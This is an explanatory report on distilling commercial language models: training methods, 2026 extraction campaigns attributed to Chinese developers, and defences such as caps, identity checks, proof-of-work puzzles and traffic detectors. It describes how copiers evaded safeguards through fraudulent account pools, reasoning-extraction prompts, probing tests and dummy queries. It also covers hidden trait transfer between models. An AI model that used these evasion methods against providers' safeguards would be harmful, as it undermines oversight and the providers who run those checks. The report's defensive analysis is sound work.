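A rival that wants to copy Penhallow's assistant has an easier task than the insurer, because the rival runs the training itself. In experiments, student models have learned a narrow skill from about a hundred of a teacher model's answers, and have come close to a leading model's mathematics scores with 800,000. In 2026, three US agencies and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers. The accusers have published far more about how many answers the companies collected than about how much the answers improved the companies' models.

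### Three ways to use the answers

The simplest way is imitation. The rival saves the assistant's replies and trains the student to write the same text. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a single reply it is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here q is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's reply, and P is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the reply so far. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The rival needs only text from the teacher to compute this loss.

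The rival can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the assistant is about to name one of three travel policies, and gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two:

KL = Σ T(v) log(T(v)/S(v)),

where T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) is the student's. In this case it comes to 0.085, and it would be 0 only if the student matched the teacher exactly.

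Both methods train toward the same student because, averaged over many replies, the imitation loss for this token equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus 0.80, a constant that depends only on the teacher. The rival needs fewer queries when replies include probabilities than when they give only the chosen letter, because one reply with probabilities shows the whole split between A, B and C.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial interfaces don't expose the information a student model needs to match the teacher's probabilities. What people now call distillation is therefore mostly imitation of text. Developers can still match probabilities when the teacher's weights are public. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists on-policy distillation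 among the methods developers now use. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

The third use is in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rival can use Penhallow's assistant as a reward model by asking it to grade those answers. It can also ask the assistant to write problems for the student to practise on. In either case, the student may learn without imitating the assistant's replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses, including requests from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria.

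In his post *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that using a rival's model as a grader adds much. He argues that such grades are unreliable, that the most capable models cost too much to use throughout reinforcement learning, and that the reported samples were small enough to suggest an experiment.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

If a reply contains only the price of a policy, the student learns just that price. If the reply also shows how the teacher worked out the price, the training loss covers each step, and the student learns to write out similar steps before its own answers. This helps it price policies for travellers who weren't in the training data.

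*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a teacher model's written reasoning helps in training a student model, using WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, while one trained without the reasoning completed 33.6 per cent. Cutting off each piece of reasoning at 500 characters lowered the result to 31.0 per cent, and cutting it off at 250 lowered it to 26.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought, which may be worse than acting without written reasoning.

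They also tried a teacher with a larger thinking budget. Its visible reasoning was no longer than before, and its student completed only 24.4 per cent of the tasks. A rival can learn only from what the provider displays, even if the teacher did more reasoning that was hidden.

Many providers now hide the full reasoning trace or show a summary. Lambert thinks answers without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. But in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models display.

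### What a student gains per example

A hundred well-chosen replies can be worth more than ten thousand poor ones. Allouah and colleagues give one way to estimate what a reply is worth to a student. Let g be the gradient of the student's error on the task the rival cares about, and h the gradient of the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's reply. The value of the reply is

v = −g · h.

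If a reply has value v, a small training step that makes the reply more likely lowers the student's error by v times the size of the step. A worked solution to a similar problem usually has a high value. One of the low-value examples in *The Distillation Game* starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Geiping and colleagues used the geometry behind this measure to design poisoned pictures.

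For narrow tasks, the gains from more queries can level off quickly. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) trained student models to explain why an account looked fraudulent, and the students stopped improving much after about 100 of the teacher's explanations. Further explanations mainly added variety of style. But more explanations kept helping in a later stage, which trained the student together with a second network that analysed links between accounts.

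*LoRi* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off after roughly 128 examples for student models of every size tested. But these models reason in internal numbers rather than written text, so the figure may not hold for a rival that sees only a commercial model's replies.

Broader skills have taken far more data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train several sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares the models' scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a collection of competition mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

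| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student's size mattered a great deal. On MATH, even the 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of the teacher, R1, but on AIME it fell 24 points short and the smallest student fell 51 points short. The comparison doesn't include the students' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much each student gained.

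The 800,000 examples contained around 4 billion tokens. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) puts the price of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost about $200,000, which a company training its own large models could easily afford.

The results from about 100 examples and from 800,000 are compatible. A student that can nearly do a task may need only a few demonstrations to do it reliably. That would also fit the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where 10,000 queries were often no better than 1,000. Learning to solve hard problems across several subjects takes more varied data. Penhallow therefore can't use a query count alone to judge how much a rival has learned. It also needs to know what the rival asked about and how capable the student was at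 the start.

### What providers and governments have reported

When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused the company of extracting reasoning traces that OpenAI's interface did not normally show. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security.

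In a February post, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic, in a letter to US senators dated 10 June, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than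 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger totals. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages below make the campaigns easier to compare. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that the count covers all of May, June and July.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
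|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot used Claude nearly twice as much as DeepSeek did in total, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some traffic twice. If Anthropic counted exchanges the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. This fits the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day. However, Anthropic may also have traced older traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter, which would make this estimate too high.

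Anthropic's September report also accuses MiniMax and another Chinese company, SenseTime, without giving counts. It also says that copiers have used queries to test Anthropic's defences.

The US government published its own account the same month, in a joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on industrial-scale distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

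### How well the accusations hold up

Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February post from internet addresses, request metadata and features of the infrastructure they used. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In MiniMax's, the timing matched the company's public product plans. Other AI companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

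These are sensible ways to identify a customer who is hiding, but the records are private, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Even with the records, working out which company sent which requests could be difficult, because Anthropic says some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

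The agencies' advisory may not provide independent confirmation, because the agencies could have relied on the same providers' data. Some of its dates are also inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives OpenAI's version name for a small GPT-5 model as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which suggests a date of August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither model can have helped to train R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025.

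DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, so the advisory may have treated several versions as one, but the period it gives would still be wrong. Its list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, a model Moonshot could have run itself because OpenAI published the weights for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which others, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

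Better public evidence comes from the developers' own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and making 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way. These documents show that Chinese developers have trained models on American models' answers, but they don't confirm the secret campaigns or the numbers of exchanges.

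Researchers can also compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but it is unsure how strong this evidence is. Two models may share phrases because both learned from a third model, or from web pages that contained AI-generated text.

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Kratsios said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, and the September advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5. A member of Moonshot's team replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. He joked that distilling Fable and training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record.

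The starting date may be wrong. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a restriction on Fable 5 in mid-June, so some people may have had access before July. Fifteen days would also be enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stages of training, though not to build K3 from them. Lambert nevertheless thinks the timing makes any influence from Fable 5 unlikely. In its September report, Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, which gives the accusation little support. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up.

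李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its original architecture. According to the same report, Dean Ball, a K3 critic who works at OpenAI, accepted that distillation alone could not explain the model's performance. Huang's denial does not rule out that Moonshot included some of Claude's answers in its training data. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims.

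Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, but China's commerce ministry has answered for the industry as a whole. In its statement on K3, the ministry rejected the accusation and described distillation as widespread in both China and the US (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the US of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

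Distillation is common, and American companies do it too. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But this doesn't address the complaints about fraudulent accounts or violations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems.

### From exchanges to gains

Even an accurate count of exchanges doesn't measure how many training examples a rival collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, which may have been valuable but isn't distillation.

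The counts also leave out some of the training data. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it obtained answers without sending the queries itself. A developer can also reuse an answer in many training runs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to companies short of computing power because they could use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

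Lambert used the February figures to estimate how much training data Moonshot and MiniMax collected. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he considered enough to make a meaningful difference to the later stages of training. By comparison, Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens for one of those stages. Lambert's estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be only about 16 billion.

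He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of that size. By the same reasoning, the 100,000 queries that Google reported would do little for a large general-purpose model, but they could be ample for teaching a narrow skill like fraud detection. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the September campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for those gains.

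Epoch AI estimated how much computing power distillation might save a company with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power. The models distilled from R1 appeared to need several times less computing power to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI put the saving across a wider range of skills at perhaps several-fold, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. It called this a weak guess, partly because some of its evidence measured savings in data and some in model size.

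People who train models mostly describe distillation as a way to get started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large improvements come afterwards. It also says that Zyphra distils from other models. Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. He puts a typical early training set at about a million prompts, and thinks answers from a rival's model help most when a developer enters a subject where it is far behind.

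A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without them, would settle how much distillation contributed, but nobody has published that experiment.

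Penhallow's comparison should also include other teachers the rival could use. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable's price, and an open-weight model such as Olmo 3 is free to download. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers have had good results with smaller, less obvious ones. If the rival can get nearly the same student from a free model, s(0) is high and Penhallow's query limit gives little protection. The limit matters most for skills that no other available model has, such as applying pricing rules that Penhallow taught its assistant from private data.

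### Safeguards and hidden traits

Anthropic says that the safeguards on Claude don't transfer to a model that an unauthorised lab distils from it. A student model can't learn some safeguards by imitation because they aren't part of the assistant's answers. For example, Penhallow may use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests and may check the identity of suspicious customers.

Refusals are different because they are answers, so a student can learn them from the training data. It will learn to refuse similar requests if the rival includes refusals in that data, but not if the rival deletes them or asks only about coding. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning ability applies to all of them. If so, a student could acquire the abilities without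 the refusals. This finding, too, comes from Anthropic's unpublished research. The student's safety also depends on any safety training the rival adds.

A student model picks up some traits from its teacher without anyone intending it. The teacher's characteristic phrases appear throughout its answers, and the student learns them along with everything else. Lambert explains that this is why some Chinese models produce answers identifying themselves as Claude.

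Traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Harmful attitudes also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

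This worked when teacher and student started from the same model, and mostly failed when they started from different ones. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let J be the table that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of that direction with Δ is

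Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the outputs are about, imitating them never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. If the two models started from different weights, Δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot train their own base models, so hidden traits are unlikely to reach them from Claude in this way. A smaller rival may be more exposed if it builds its student on the same public model that Penhallow used, because the two would then share a starting point. If the insurer succeeded in making Penhallow's assistant favour its travel policy, the rival's student might pick up the same preference from answers on unrelated topics, even if the rival deleted every mention of travel insurance from the data.

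## Limiting queries and recognising extraction in the traffic

Penhallow can limit how many questions each customer asks, charge for each question, check who its customers are, or look for suspicious patterns in the traffic. These measures work best against a rival who needs millions of answers, and do little against the insurer, who can measure a tendency with about a thousand. Most of the measures also depend on Penhallow knowing which accounts belong to the same customer.

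### Caps on each account

A rate limit restricts how many requests one account can send in a given time. It slows an attacker who has a single account and is in a hurry. An attacker with many accounts can divide the work among them. To send Q queries in T days under a cap of c queries per account per day, the attacker needs

accounts = Q/(c × T).

The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026 involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. Under Penhallow's cap of 500 questions a day per account, that would take 1,280 accounts. The operators reportedly used almost 25,000, so each account averaged only about 26 requests a day. Anthropic's September report gives the figures needed to do the same calculation for other campaigns.

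| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

The averages over longer periods probably understate how many requests an account sent per day while it was active, because accounts open and close during a campaign. If each of the 25,000 accounts lasted only 5 of the 45 days, it would have averaged about 230 requests a day over those 5 days.

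For comparison, someone who uses an assistant at work might send 20 or 30 messages a day. A coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and test software, sends a new request every time it reads a file or runs a test. At one request every 15 seconds, it would send 960 in four hours. The accounts in the April to June campaign were therefore about as active, on average, as an office worker's account, and those at Alibaba's peak were about as active as one developer's coding agent.

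A cap low enough to stop either campaign would stop honest customers too. If Penhallow lowered its cap from 500 to 20, collecting 28.8 million replies in 45 days would take 32,000 accounts, but the office worker would reach the cap before the end of the day. A cap of 1,000 would allow the coding agent's traffic, but also all of Alibaba's peak traffic. Accounts are not especially scarce either. In February, Anthropic described a single proxy network, a service that resells access to models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

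### Quotas and prices

A quota limits an account's total use over a longer period, such as a month. It slows an attacker who stays just under the daily cap. With only the daily cap, one account could just finish the insurer's map of 50 topics in the four months between retrainings. A quota of 3,000 questions a month would limit that account to 12,000 in that time, so the insurer would need five accounts. The rival would need about 6,400 accounts to collect its 28.8 million replies, still far fewer than the 25,000 in the June accusation.

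Penhallow could count tokens instead of requests. The rival wants long answers with the reasoning written out, while the insurer wants only the name of a policy. If the assistant answers travel questions in 300 tokens, measuring one topic takes about 320,000 tokens. At Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a copier would use that many in 13 to 32 exchanges. A token quota therefore restricts copying much more than measuring a tendency, but it also restricts honest coding agents, which read and write long files.

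Charging for each request has a similar effect on anyone who pays the bill. If Penhallow's price rose from a tenth of a cent to one cent per request, 28.8 million requests would cost $288,000 instead of $28,800. The insurer would pay about $11 to measure one topic, up from about $1.

But many of the copiers reported in 2026 avoided the list price. According to Anthropic, proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use someone's account. When a key is stolen, a higher price hurts only the customer it was stolen from. NSA, CISA and FBI also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. Raising the price per request doesn't affect these companies, because a subscription costs the same however much they use it.

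The agencies advise providers to compare what each account pays with what it uses. An account that pays $20 a month and uses $600 worth of answers at list price is a sensible one to investigate first, though it may belong to a legitimate heavy user.

### Checking who the customer is

An identity check makes false accounts more expensive. If a convincing false identity costs $10, then 25,000 accounts cost $250,000. The check doesn't stop the insurer, which can open an account in its own name because asking an assistant about travel insurance is ordinary.

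In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. By September, its systems could also require users to prove their identity after signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic banned accounts that failed. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers the trouble, but it misses attackers the provider hasn't noticed.

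A provider can also impose stricter rules on new accounts. One of Anthropic's rules stops developers from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the model's reasoning. Such edits are a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning. For several models, Anthropic applied the rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation abuse among new accounts. For a later model, Fable 5.2, it applied the rule to all API accounts. Account age alone is a weak test in the long run, since attackers can steal old accounts or open accounts early and wait.

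Identity checks fail when an attacker's requests come through a genuine customer's account. Stolen API keys, for example, may belong to companies that passed every check. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, apparently to collect other people's conversations with American models. The users may not have known that anyone was copying the answers.

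Banning accounts may also help only briefly. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

### Puzzles that get harder as answers reveal more

A provider can require computing time from customers instead of money. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a customer's computer should solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles are easy for ordinary customers and get harder for those whose queries reveal an unusual amount about the model.

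The server sends a string of characters. The customer's computer adds an ending and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number of bits that look random. It keeps trying new endings until the bits begin with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the puzzle takes 2ᵏ tries on average, or about a million for k = 20 and two million for k = 21. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

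To choose k, the server estimates how much each answer reveals about the training data. Dziedzic and colleagues trained a group of separate models on the defender's data, 250 of them for handwritten digits, and had them vote on every query. The more the models disagree on an answer, the higher its score. The server adds up each customer's scores and compares the total with that expected of an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. The time the server demands grows exponentially with the difference, doubling about every 93 units under the settings used in the experiments.

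These are the results for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Attacker who alters a few real digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 91 seconds | 81.4% |
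| Attacker who generates images | 2 million | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
| Attacker with plenty of real digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The first row gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the ordinary customer's answers. Ordinary customers waited 14 per cent longer in this experiment, 3 per cent longer with photographs of house numbers and 23 per cent longer with CIFAR-10. The attacker with unrelated photographs waited almost 300 times as long. But the attacker with plenty of real digits made the best copy and waited no longer than an ordinary customer. That attacker sent typical images in random order, which is how Dziedzic and colleagues define an ordinary customer's behaviour.

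Someone copying a chat assistant can also get typical queries. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded real customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi replayed its own users' past conversations. A defence that places a heavier burden on unusual queries would probably have burdened both companies little more than ordinary customers. It might instead burden an honest customer with unusual needs, such as a translator of medieval Latin, as heavily as an attacker.

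Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose the queries with the lowest expected penalty. These attackers incurred smaller penalties, but their copies were less accurate in most cases. Opening more accounts is a more promising tactic for attackers, because each new account starts with a total of zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the penalty for each query separately, so that splitting queries across accounts gains nothing, but they left testing this to future work. Penhallow would also need a different way of measuring what answers reveal before it could use the method, since training 250 versions of a chat assistant would cost far more than most copying does.

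### A thousand questions fit under every limit

With one account, the insurer would need three days to send its 1,070 queries on a single topic under a cap of 500 a day, and 54 days under a cap of 20. The queries would use about a third of a monthly quota of 3,000 and cost $11 at one cent each. If puzzles delayed Penhallow's ordinary customers as little as they did in the digit experiment, the puzzles would add about one second in total to the 1,070 queries.

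Penhallow would have to allow each account fewer than nine questions a day to keep the insurer from finishing within four months on one account, and the insurer could get around that limit by opening a second. No service that people use for everyday work could run with a limit this tight, so a provider should assume that anyone who wants to measure a few tendencies can do so.

The insurer's traffic won't look strange either, because its queries have to imitate real customers' questions. The more closely they do, the harder they are to notice. Copying a model takes far more queries, so a provider has more to look for.

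### Early detection from the pattern of queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried to detect extraction by measuring how similar a customer's queries are to one another. For each new image, their method finds the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between the two. An honest customer's distances roughly form a bell curve, while an attacker who keeps altering the same images by a fixed amount produces spikes at a few distances.

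The standard Shapiro–Wilk test scores how closely the distances follow a bell curve, with a maximum of 1 for a perfect match. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it raises an alarm if the score drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.96 for a classifier of handwritten digits, it detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms.

Traffic signs were harder. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 it caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of batches of 50 honest queries. That figure excludes honest queries from a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those pictures resemble one another much as an attacker's do, and they set off many false alarms at the higher threshold.

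Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could avoid an alarm by adding 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one, to fill in the missing parts of the bell curve. In one case, 1,600 useful queries needed 14,274 dummies, which would cost about $14 at Penhallow's price. The estimate is a lower bound, because Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances the dummies should have without making the images, and several simple ways of making them failed. Using more accounts is easier. Sixteen accounts could have sent 100 of the useful queries each, and PRADA would never have started testing any of them.

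Later attacks could evade PRADA without disguising their queries. The attack in *ES Attack* (2020) generates images from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of its 300,000 queries. *D-ADD* (2025) judges PRADA unsuitable against attackers who query a model with unrelated public pictures, because the distances between those pictures are similar to those in legitimate traffic.

### Recognising a campaign in 2026

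Providers now examine what accounts have in common as well as what each customer asks. In February, Anthropic gave an example of a prompt resembling those in real extraction campaigns, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers might ask for the same thing, but the prompt becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

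Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, including attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning. It also links related accounts, such as DeepSeek's, which shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Linking removes the advantage of having many accounts, because an account that sends 860 requests a day looks like a coding agent but a group of 3,500 such accounts does not. By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation so that it could act against the whole group.

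The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI adds two signals: new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large companies' legitimate work can look the same, so volume alone doesn't establish abuse. Proxy networks make abuse harder to identify by mixing the copier's requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning an account in such a network may cut off both the copier and ordinary people who bought access from a reseller.

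An attacker can also divide the work among several providers. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and they recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing could also help when an attacker switches to another model. In one campaign, Zhipu moved from Anthropic's Fable to another company's model and an older Claude model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

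Other providers have reported similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators worked entirely through conversations with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases, so the evidence was in the traffic.

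Blocking requests can show an attacker which techniques still work. Anthropic describes a copier that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, and the copier then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. The test was tiny compared with the millions of requests that followed, so a provider has to recognise such a test quickly to prevent the attack.

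Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. This is the most encouraging figure any provider has published, but it concerns hidden reasoning, and a copier can still learn from ordinary answers. The figure also leaves out any campaign that Anthropic's systems missed both before and after the change, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises.

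### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than hostile ones, because honest accounts are far more common. Suppose Penhallow has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 3,500 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 3,325 hostile accounts and 9,965 honest ones, so only one flagged account in four is hostile.

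In general, if h is the share of accounts that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest accounts that it flags, the chance that a flagged account is hostile is

hd/(hd + (1 − h)f).

When hostile accounts are rare, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. In the example, increasing d from 95 to 100 per cent raises the chance that a flagged account is hostile from 25 to only 26 per cent, while lowering f from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises it to 77 per cent.

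Anthropic's reported false alarm rate is in that lower range. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, gives a rate below 0.1 per cent, along with bans on tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The effect on honest customers depends on whether that rate applies to accounts or to requests. If a system wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, a coding agent that sends 860 requests a day will have nearly one blocked a day on average. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) says that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks.

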